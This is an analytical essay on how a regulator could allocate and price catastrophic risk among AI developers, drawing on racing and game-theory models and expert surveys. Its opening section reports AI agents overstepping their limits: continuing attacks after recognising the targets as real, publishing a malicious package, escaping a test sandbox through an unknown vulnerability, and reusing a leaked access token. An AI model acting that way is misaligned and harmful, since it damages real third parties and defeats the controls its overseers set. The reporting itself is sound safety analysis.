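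Anthropic's account suggests a somewhat broader cause: the open internet connection, which was common to all three of its incidents. The incidents occurred in different scenarios, and Anthropic mentions a matching name in only one of them. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

This cluster would be very surprising if the developers' incidents were independent. If each developer had a 5% chance of such an incident in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of all four having one would be about 6 in a million. If a single evaluator's mistake affected all of them, the chance of all four having one could be close to 5%.

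The damage still depended partly on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped once it had done so. Google says that Gemini also stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies. The developers shared the faulty test, but the models responded differently, so even in this case the risk was only partly common.

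A separate incident at OpenAI did not involve a shared evaluator. In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Claude models in Irregular's tests did not have to break through a barrier, because the connection was already open.

Developers' risks can also be linked without a shared flaw, when one developer's failure makes another's easier. This happened in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave models from OpenAI and another laboratory internet access without telling the models exactly how they could use it. The institute later identified 19 events in which the models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and in one of these it reused a GitHub access token that the other laboratory's agent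 had left in public view.

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and they can't show what proportion of catastrophic risk comes from causes that developers share. The way they were discovered also makes shared causes look more frequent than they are. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure, and Irregular then told OpenAI about its own case. Once one developer finds a fault, the others know where to look, while faults peculiar to one developer may stay hidden. But the incidents do show that separate companies can depend on the same supplier for a safety precaution. The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling would create a similar dependence, because the same assessors would judge every company. If the assessors all overlooked the same danger, every company could exceed its limit in the same month.

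### Charging developers for an overlapping total

When risks overlap, a regulator that wants to charge each developer for its part of the total can't simply measure how much the total would fall without that developer. The critic who told Krueger that a developer can add much less than an equal share of the risk used an example that makes this clear. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to do so settles the outcome, because its AI prevents any later one from taking over if it is safe, and it has only a 10% chance of being safe. With n developers, the probability of disaster is

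0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the AI | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, removing any one of them lowers the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. If the regulator charged each developer for that amount, the charges would cover 8.64 of the 89.28 points of risk, and nobody would pay for the other 80 or more.

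A Shapley share avoids the gap by averaging what a developer adds to the risk over every order in which the developers could have arrived. Each of the three is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its share is the average of 72, 14.4 and 2.88, or 29.76 points. The three shares add up to exactly 89.28 points. In the earlier case of two companies selling equally dangerous unguarded models, the same method assigns each company half of the danger.

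*Quantified Risk Budgeting* recommends Shapley shares or a method from finance called Euler allocation. A developer's Euler share is its risk multiplied by the rate at which the total rises with that risk. Euler shares add up to the total only if doubling every risk would double the total. Two independent developers at 30% would get shares of 21 percentage points each, which leaves 9 points of their 51% combined risk unassigned. If the regulator measures hazards instead, the shares add up to the total, and each developer's share is its own hazard.

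Shapley shares are better suited to dividing a bill than to deciding who may take more risk. Suppose that A, B and C create 80, 20 and 5 units of fully common risk, for a total of 80. All three split the first 5 units equally, A and B split the next 15, and A alone is assigned the last 60. Their shares are about 69.2, 9.2 and 1.7. If C took one more unit, its share would rise by a third of a unit, but the total would stay at 80. A charge based on the shares would therefore discourage C from taking extra risk that does not raise the total. The regulator should divide permission to take risk according to the slope of the total with respect to each developer's risk, and could use Shapley shares to divide costs such as a compensation fund.

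The critic's example also shows that improving a developer can help more than removing it. If one of the three raised its chance of building a safe AI from 10% to 20%, the total would fall from 89.28% to 85.97%, compared with 86.4% if that developer left. Amodei's claim that a careful company can reduce the overall danger is therefore consistent with these assumptions, though the example assumes that the company is more careful.

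### Why large catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A regulator with the right formula for the total can still go wrong by valuing each risk separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask what a society should give up to prevent several disasters that would each reduce its consumption. In one example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Society would sacrifice up to 40% of its consumption, now and at that date, to prevent one disaster if the other were still going to happen. It would sacrifice up to 60%, not 80%, to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when society has already given up much of its consumption.

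Now suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project on its own is worth more than it costs. On Martin and Pindyck's measure of welfare, where less negative is better, preventing neither disaster scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73, and preventing exactly one scores −4.62. The best plan therefore prevents only one. In a case with three disasters, the best plan prevents the second and third but not the first, even though the first offers the largest benefit relative to its cost and would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

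Martin and Pindyck find the same interdependence when projects are not all-or-nothing and society can choose how far to reduce the frequency of each disaster. They describe their contribution as largely theoretical, and their main model assumes that the average frequency of each type of disaster is known.

The disasters in the example leave survivors. If a second disaster would make people poorer, preventing the first becomes more valuable, because the survivors will need the income more. The most that society would pay to prevent one disaster therefore rises from 33% to 40% of consumption when the other is also a threat. With extinction, a second threat makes preventing the first less valuable. Removing a developer with a 30% risk lowers the total risk by 30 percentage points if it is the only developer, but by only 21 if another developer with the same, independent risk remains. A regulator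 has to know what kind of catastrophe it faces before it can tell whether other dangers strengthen or weaken the case for reducing a particular one.

Martin and Pindyck note that the same reasoning applies to projects that might make society much richer, which is what AI developers promise. Suppose two developers would each double everyone's consumption. Under the welfare measure in their example, the second doubling is worth half as much as the first. A regulator that estimated each developer's benefit curve separately and then added the two would therefore overstate their combined benefit.

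For small projects, such as a dam that protects one valley, Martin and Pindyck accept the usual method of comparing each project's benefit with its cost. A regulator dividing 105 chances in a million among ordinary products could use the same method. But if the developers could double the world's income or end the world, the regulator would have to recalculate every developer's margin each time it changed another's allowance.

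## How racing changes each developer's risk and benefit

If a regulator lets one company train a stronger AI model, its rivals may speed up to keep their customers, so the permission adds more risk than the company itself creates. The permission can also add less risk than that if the company publishes safety research that others use. In both cases, a developer's own risk is not an accurate measure of how much the developer adds to the total.

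### The rule with side effects

Since some of the risk that A causes now appears at other companies, it is easier to write the rule in terms of something a regulator can control directly. Let xᵢ be the computing power that developer i may spend on building stronger models. Total benefit W and total hazard H each depend on the whole list x₁, …, xₙ. Maximising W while keeping H within its limit gives, for every developer that does some research,

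∂W/∂xᵢ = λ ∂H/∂xᵢ.

The left side is what one more unit of computing power for developer i adds to everyone's benefit. The right side is λ times what that unit adds to everyone's risk. If developers do not affect one another, the equation reduces to the earlier rule.

Suppose one more unit of computing power would raise A's own risk by 1 unit, prompt a foreign laboratory to add 0.5, and support published safety research that lowers B's risk by 0.2. Total risk would rise by 1.3 units. At the earlier shadow price of 0.22 per unit of risk, the extra computing power must bring society at least 0.29 of benefit. A expects to gain 0.40, but 0.15 of that would come from customers who leave B for a similar product. If the foreign laboratory's extra work brings no benefit, society gains only 0.25, and the regulator should refuse. A regulator who considered only A's own risk and benefit would compare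 0.40 with 0.22 and approve.

When a regulator fixes B's and C's computing power, they can't respond to A by adding more, so the rival that A provokes is a foreign one. If the regulator can bind only A, it has to count every rival's reaction, including any benefit that reaction brings.

Such reactions can make an otherwise helpful policy harmful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers that divide computing power between performance and safety would respond to subsidies. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because that developer can win the race and still have enough computing power for safety. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often reduces safety. Subsidies that make developers more evenly matched can also reduce safety when better-performing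 systems take more resources to make safe, because the developers neglect safety to win.

### Exchange rates for permits

Economists faced a simpler version of this problem with pollution. A tonne of smoke from a factory upwind of a town does more harm than a tonne from a factory downwind, so letting the two trade permits tonne for tonne can make the town's air worse. Arrow's solution was a separate market for each kind of harm between each polluter and each victim. But *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) points out that each of these markets has only one buyer and one seller, so nothing forces them to a competitive price.

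Montgomery proposed licences to pollute a particular place. If a tonne from the upwind factory adds twice as much pollution to the town's air as a tonne from the other factory, the upwind factory needs twice as many of the town's licences per tonne, so the exchange rate between their emissions is two to one. A competitive market in such licences meets the target at the lowest cost. But a factory needs licences for every place its smoke reaches, which makes trading expensive.

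A catastrophe that reaches everyone is easier in this respect, because one set of licences covers the whole world. Take the three-use example again, with benefit curves of 4√r, 2√r and √r and a total of 105 units, but suppose that each unit of risk A takes provokes a foreign laboratory into taking another. A must now surrender two permits per unit. The best division becomes:

| Developer | Own risk | Permits needed | Benefit of one more unit of own risk |
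|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32.3 | 64.6 | 0.352 |
| B | 32.3 | 32.3 | 0.176 |
| C | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.176 |

A's last unit of risk is worth twice as much as B's, as it should be, because each unit A takes adds twice as much to total risk. A regulator who moved units from B to A until the two values matched would push total risk above the limit. The old division of 80, 20 and 5 would create 185 units. A developer whose safety research removed half a unit of risk elsewhere for each unit the developer took would need only half a permit per unit, and one that removed more risk than it created should receive permits instead of surrendering them.

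An AI developer's rate is hard to find because it depends on how rivals react, whereas a factory's depends mainly on wind and distance, which engineers can study.

### A prize taken from rivals

A developer's benefit is just as easy to misjudge, because much of what it gains by arriving first would otherwise have gone to someone else. Gan isolates this part of the incentive in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three developers during the period the AI Futures Project describes between automated coding and AI that surpasses top human experts. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for research into stronger models, puts 5% into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three businesses. If they survive, each keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize.

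Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch to a later model. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time. Gan sets the prize at half of the industry's final value. If three developers each have a business worth 100, the prize is worth 300. When all three are level, each has an expected stake of 200, made up of its own business and a one-in-three chance at the prize.

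If one developer speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier, its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5. It also receives its 200 a month sooner, which is worth 0.5 at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year. Before counting the added danger, it gains 5.5 and its rivals lose 5 between them, so the three developers together gain only 0.5.

This is a problem for any scheme that relies on developers' bids. Tietenberg (2003) explains that permits in a perfectly competitive market flow to their highest-valued use, but value there means value to the holder. If every developer overbid elevenfold, as in this example, the permits would still go to the right developers, although the price would make R look far too small. In practice the overbidding would vary, because a month matters most to a developer level with its rival and hardly at all to one far behind. Permits would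 therefore tend to go to the developers in the closest race.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan compares these gains with what he calls the value of a month, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in service for longer. At full speed, each month of delay removes 10.8% of hazard through the extra knowledge and adds 2.6% through the extra exposure, for a net value of about 8.3% after rounding.

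That figure applies when all three developers slow down. If one developer alone arrives a month earlier, it adds only a third as much hazard, or about 2.75%. It loses 5.5 of its expected stake of 200 and gains 5.5 from the extra speed, so its margin is zero and it has no reason to change pace. But each of its two rivals also loses 5.5 from the added hazard. Together, the three developers lose 16.5 and gain 0.5.

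A developer in the race therefore accepts another month of delay only if the industry's hazard would fall by at least 8.3% were everyone to slow equally. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers to maximise their combined payoff. Nobody gets ahead by moving at the common pace, and the rule counts all of the hazard, so it accepts a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%. He also removes the contest for the prize and the neglect of others' losses one at a time:

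| Case | Hazard reduction that justifies a month | Research share | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only; each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No contest; each counts a third of its hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's arrival formula to the 3.1% share. The other figures are his.

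Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all of their hazard, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which closes only 39% of the gap. Averaging over the two orders, as a Shapley share does, gives 65%. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard in effect gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap and the average falls to 44%, so the prize is no longer the larger cause of the gap.

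The contest looks important partly because of how Gan built the model. He assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then set how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that share. His result shows that impatience and neglected hazard alone could not produce such a fast race at a 75% risk, but not how strongly the prize affects any actual company.

The 69 months aren't an ideal pace either, because the common rule leaves out the benefits to customers and the deaths of everyone without a stake in the three companies. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

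The calibration fails under several conditions, even though the inputs are only illustrative:

- If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50% research share stable. With a 9-month period, the value of a month peaks at a 16% share and then falls. The point where gains and losses balance at 50% is therefore the worst choice nearby, and a developer would do better by almost stopping or by racing flat out.
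- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, impatience and neglected hazard push developers past a 50% share without any contest.
- It also fails if a 12-month pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from keeping existing models in service.

Correcting these failures would not necessarily stop developers from racing. When Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, developers put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, so developers would race even under a common rule.

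### When only one developer slows

If one of Gan's three developers slows to the common-rule share while its rivals choose their own shares, the rivals reduce their research from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the improvement from holding all three to the common rule. Most of it comes from the slower developer's own lower hazard, since the chance would have fallen to 61% even if its rivals had not reacted.

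Putting Gan's numbers into his payoff formula shows who bears the cost. Each business is again worth 100 and the prize 300, and the values allow for delay and the chance of catastrophe:

| Case | Expected value to the developer that acts alone | Expected value to each of the others | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 48 | 48 | 75% |
| One slows and the others adjust | 38 | 102 | 57% |
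| All three follow the common rule | 159 | 159 | 6% |
| One breaks the rule and races at 50% | 224 | 54 | 39% |

The careful developer more than doubles its rivals' expected value but lowers its own. A voluntary promise by all three developers does not solve the problem, because each could raise its expected value from 159 to 224 by breaking the promise.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about restraint by one company. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, summarises their finding that when one firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times each business, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In his baseline the prize is worth exactly three times each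 business, so a small slowdown produces no reaction at first, although a large one does. A regulator who set a permanent exchange rate after observing one small change could therefore get even the direction of later reactions wrong.

Helping rivals with safety can also lead them to speed up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. A company that publishes a safety technique should therefore get credit for the reduction that remains after its rivals have sped up.

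### Two rivals or ten

How another developer affects the race depends on how the model treats shared danger. In Gan's baseline, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95% and face 81%. He assumes that the industry's hazard at a given pace is the same however many developers share it, so each newcomer reduces the share of the hazard that every developer counts as its own. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the incentive to race is strongest with three developers and weakens as more join. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases he calculates, from one to five, because there are more sources of danger.

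In their working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that dividing an industry among more firms increases the danger, but for a different reason. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has negative expected value for the firm that reaches it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical level, giving each firm more resources can improve safety.

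A model by one of the same economists, in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), suggests the opposite. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology whose danger threshold nobody knows. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which improves the player's odds of winning a prize. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted technology. A player more careful than the least careful one therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players choose the same restrictions. The player who most wants to win determines how strict those restrictions can be.

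Polborn's formula for a simple case gives the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome. Here, each player values the prize at only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe:

| Players | 10% more strength multiplies a player's odds against a rival by 1.3 | 10% more strength multiplies them by 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The danger is greatest with two players, because a small advantage is less likely to win the prize against nine rivals than against one. Each player also loses everything in a catastrophe it causes, no matter how many others die, so unlike Gan's developers, it cannot treat most of the added danger as falling on others.

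The two sets of results have opposite implications for whether to license a third developer. Polborn's seem more relevant if one reckless model would doom everyone and a second would add little risk, and Gan's if each developer is a separate source of danger. There is too little incident data to tell which is closer to the truth, so a regulator can't assume in advance whether a new developer would affect its rivals for better or worse.

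### Two stable outcomes with equal margins

In Polborn's model, removing every restriction is always a stable outcome, even when a much safer one exists. Suppose two players could hold the chance of catastrophe at 6.7%, but it would be 90% with no restrictions. If both have removed their restrictions, neither gains by restoring its own, because the other's technology is just as dangerous and restraint only lowers its own chance of winning. Both would much prefer the safer outcome. Polborn notes that they might naturally settle on it, and would do so if they moved one after another.

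Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pair of outcomes in their model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Hazard begins above a safety threshold, which rises steadily. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

The conditions are simplest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant h. Let full speed be 1 and let the threshold rise at speed g. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which that profit shrinks with its rival's.

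1. A firm at the threshold that paces for a short time t gives up (1 − g)t of capability and avoids ht of cumulative hazard.
2. If its rival races regardless, the lost capability costs it a fraction α(1 − g)t of its later profit. Racing therefore remains its best reply as long as h is no more than (1 − g)α.
3. If both firms pace, each loses only (α − β)(1 − g)t, because its rival is also less capable. Joint pacing is worthwhile once h is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

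Between these two values of h, both racing and pacing are stable. This range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. Below the range, the firms cannot sustain pacing from a level start. Above it, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains from slowing for a while even if its rival always races.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example inside this range, in which hazard rises with distance above the threshold. Two level firms would each get 0.40 times a firm's current yearly profit from pacing forever and about 0.345 times from racing forever. A firm that starts slightly ahead and slows while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 times, so it would keep racing, although both firms would be better off pacing.

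Two identical firms at the same capability and speed have the same marginal benefit per unit of risk whether both are racing or both are pacing, so checking that their margins are equal doesn't show which outcome is better. A small experiment with one firm wouldn't show this either, because neither firm wants to change pace on its own. The regulator has to compare each outcome's total benefit and risk, as it does with all-or-nothing projects. A binding limit on total risk can rule out racing if racing would exceed it, but the regulator can't determine whether it would from the firms' equal margins.

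Voluntary pacing is possible in this model because the firms can respond to each other. Each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. Voluntary pacing fails in Gan's model because developers choose one research share for the whole period, so nobody can punish a developer that breaks a promise.

The threat works only if firms notice a breach in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that keep new models secret until deployment. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react. If hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to reveal progress earlier.

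In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another preprint, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when to deploy, so even an enormous loss does not slow the race. Which conclusion applies depends on whether a developer believes its own delay would make the catastrophe less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that slows at the threshold lowers the hazard, but a follower that slows does not.

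### Binding every developer

The equimarginal rule can still guide a planner who sets binding limits for every developer, because no developer can then speed up in response to what another is allowed to do. The planner can also ignore profits that only move from one company to another. The planner first chooses between whole outcomes, such as racing and pacing, and then compares how much each developer adds to total benefit and total risk near the chosen outcome. If the developers differ, the best plan may give them different research shares, whereas Gan's common rule gives them all the same share.

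The planner still needs a way to detect secret progress and an estimate of how foreign developers will react. Gan describes an alternative that would remove the reward for speed without setting anyone's pace. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each one's research would speed up the whole industry and all of its hazard. Developers would then voluntarily slow to the common-rule pace. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

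A developer acting alone has no fixed total of risk to divide. If it gives up a unit of risk because the unit seems worth less than λ, nobody transfers that unit to a better use, and a rival may add one of its own. The developer can still ask whether slowing down would lower the overall danger, and in Gan's example it would, by 18 percentage points. But the answer depends on what its rivals would do next, and the developer can't find it by comparing its own margin with theirs.

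## Whether the margins can be measured well enough

Even a planner with power over every developer would have to estimate each developer's marginal benefit per unit of risk. The planner would need to measure benefit in a unit that works for both chatbots and drug discovery.

Ranking the uses by danger doesn't give this ratio. In the three-use example, the best division of 105 units gives A 80, B 20 and C 5. At that division, A is by far the most dangerous use, but taking a unit from A loses as much benefit as taking one from C. At the equal split, all three uses are equally dangerous, but A's next unit adds four times as much benefit as C's.

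### Probabilities by type of risk

Some industries quantify catastrophic risk. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds often leave out the circumstances that determine whether a capability leads to harm, such as who is trying to misuse it, so two models that cross the same threshold can carry very different risks. They also found little research that explicitly estimates AI risks. The European code of practice accepts ratings such as "moderate", but nobody can calculate a marginal change in risk from such ratings.

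They also found no settled way to combine a model's separate risks into one judgment. A regulator could add them with weights, let a reduction in one offset an increase in another, or reject any model with even one unacceptable risk. Combining risks is easier if the total counts only catastrophes, because the regulator doesn't have to weigh discrimination against bioweapons. But even catastrophes can differ greatly in how much harm they cause.

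The largest recent set of estimates comes from a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each type of risk they knew about, from a list of 24, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm within five years. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

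| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The panel estimated that, without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 types had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each type. The intervals show the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual experts disagreed much more widely, especially about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe more strictly, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of 0.01% to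 0.35% by 2030.

The definition of catastrophe also mixes outcomes of very different sizes. At the value of $10 million per life that Jones uses, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A regulator that treated the two outcomes as equal would badly misjudge the risk from any use that mainly threatened one of them.

A regulator also can't add up the 24 probabilities to get a total, because the types overlap. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count under both of the first two rows. The panel did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it gave no probabilities for individual developers. It rated seven kinds of actor on how vulnerable and how responsible they are, and it treated all developers of general-purpose AI as one kind.

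The closest thing to a margin in the study is the drop between the two columns, which implies that pragmatic safeguards would lower the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. But the survey had no question about what benefit the safeguards would sacrifice, and different experts may have imagined different safeguards. There is even less evidence for individual companies. The AI Futures Project points out that an existing METR assessment, for which companies volunteered access, contains no quantitative risk estimates.

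### How wrong the estimates can be

The rule doesn't need perfect estimates to beat an equal split. Suppose the true benefit curves are aᵢ√r, but the regulator believes that they are bᵢ√r. It gives each use a share of R proportional to bᵢ². Substituting these shares into the true curves gives the fraction of the best possible benefit that society receives:

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)].

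Doubling every bᵢ leaves this fraction unchanged, so errors in the bᵢ affect the division of R only when they change the ratios between the bᵢ. A regulator that overrates every use by the same factor still divides R correctly.

| What the regulator believes | A | B | C | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true curves | 80 | 20 | 5 | 46.96 |
| C is three times as valuable as it is | 57.9 | 14.5 | 32.6 | 43.8 |
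| All three are equally valuable | 35 | 35 | 35 | 41.4 |
| B is three times as valuable as it is | 31.7 | 71.3 | 2.0 | 40.8 |
| A's curve is C's, and C's is A's | 5 | 20 | 80 | 26.8 |

If a regulator overrates C threefold, its allocation still beats the equal split, because A keeps more than half of the units. If it overrates B threefold, its allocation does slightly worse than the equal split, because B then appears more valuable than A. Swapping the best and worst uses loses 43% of the attainable benefit. Rough estimates can therefore help, but a regulator that reverses the ranking would do better to split the units equally.

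Errors can also affect all three uses at once. If the regulator's estimate of each coefficient is independently either double or half the true value, with equal probability, the total benefit averages 43.1. The average falls to the equal split's 41.4 when the errors reach a factor of about 2.4. These figures depend on how much the uses differ. If all three had the same curve, any error in the coefficients' relative sizes would make the division worse than an equal one.

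A regulator that doubts its own ranking can hedge by choosing a division halfway between the equal split and the one its estimates recommend. If the estimates are right, the halfway division yields 45.3, only 1.7 less than the recommended one. If they have A and C the wrong way round, it yields 36.0, compared with 26.8 for the recommended one. The halfway division has the higher expected yield of these two if the chance of such a swap is above about 15%.

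Mistakes about risk are more dangerous than mistakes about benefit because they can push the total over the limit. Suppose assessors put A's risk at half its true level. A then seems to produce more benefit per unit of risk than it does, so the rule gives it a larger allowance, 90.8 of the 105 units. Its true risk is twice that, or 181.6, which brings the true total to 195.8.

### Choosing before anyone knows how safety research works

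Gan examines a different kind of uncertainty in his preprint on computing power. In his scenario, a regulator must decide how one company divides its computing power among research into stronger models, safety research and serving customers before anyone knows how well safety research works. The division then stays constant.

The model has 13 versions of the safety technology. In some, safety research is less productive or its lessons fade as models get stronger. In others, safety research also speeds up the development of stronger models, or danger continues after development ends. For each version, Gan calculates how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under a fixed rule than under the best rule available to a regulator who knew which version applied. He calls this difference "regret" and chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret across the versions.

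In the main case, customers may lose services worth up to 11.5% of what they would have received during a full-speed development period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan assumes that customers can use all the computing power that research releases once development ends. The chosen rule puts 50% of computing power into research on stronger models, 14.5% into safety and 35.5% into serving customers:

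| Safety technology | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Under the fixed rule | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0.0 |
| Research half again as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0.0 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0.0 |
| Safety work also speeds up capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |

At every budget tested, regret never exceeded 0.28 points in the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability. In those versions, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and the best rule hardly changes across them. If safety work also advances capability, stronger models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could fit more safety research within the same budget. The rule in the table has its largest regret, 5.9 points, in a version where safety work advances capability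 and safety research benefits from growing computing power.

The regulator should therefore find out first whether safety work speeds up capability. Knowing this in advance would remove the 5.9 points of regret, while knowing whether safety research is weak would remove none of them. A rule can have low regret and still leave a high risk. When safety research is a quarter as productive, the rule is as good as any that Gan compares it with, but the chance of catastrophe is still about 97%.

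This is encouraging for a regulator that knows little about safety research, but the test compares only rules with constant shares, relies on assumed hazards, and covers one company. It also takes the value of services to customers as known. In a separate exercise, Gan varies how quickly that value levels off as customers get more computing power. If it grows with the square root of computing power, all the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers. If it grows with the fourth root, the best constant rule also cuts the share for research into stronger models from 50% to 38%. Who should give up computing power therefore depends on the shape of this curve, which Gan treats as a choice about how to value services.

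Company accounts don't yet supply the missing numbers. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, but according to Gan this figure relies on best-effort labels covering a single week. Even a perfect record of where the computing power went would not show how much the safety work reduced risk.

### Who gains from a wrong number

Developers have a reason to overstate benefits and understate risks, so their errors probably won't cancel out. A price on risk discourages overstating benefits fairly well, because a developer has to pay for any extra units of risk it is allowed. But a price does not stop a developer from understating its risk. If it persuaded assessors to halve their estimate, it would pay half as much for each unit of risk it actually imposed.

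Accurate assessments therefore matter more than honest claims about benefit. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. They list remedies such as pooled funding, regulators who assign assessors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Assessors also need access inside the company, since tests of a model's outputs alone tend to miss risks.

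Buck Shlegeris doubts that regulators will get accurate figures. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), he accepts that a legal limit on each company's yearly risk of AI takeover would lead to efficient choices between safety and usefulness. But he expects companies to impose risks of around 10% or 20% a year, which would seem insane to regulators. A government that believed such figures would take much more drastic international action instead of arguing about what level of risk to permit. So if an official assessment found that companies were within the limit, he would almost certainly conclude that the assessment was wrong.

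The AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year for each company, which is within the range Shlegeris expects. But the project imagines a government that knowingly permits this much risk, whereas Shlegeris thinks a government willing to acknowledge this much risk would not accept it. If he is right, an official estimate below the limit would be weak evidence that a company was safe.

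Shlegeris also explains how the figures could be wrong even if nobody lies. Assessors have to make arguments that an important audience will find reasonable, so they concentrate on the dangers they can justify to that audience. Companies then work on those dangers, even if others are worse. Partly for this reason, he favours AI control, a set of techniques for preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. He thinks outsiders can test these techniques more reliably than they can test whether a model has the right goals.

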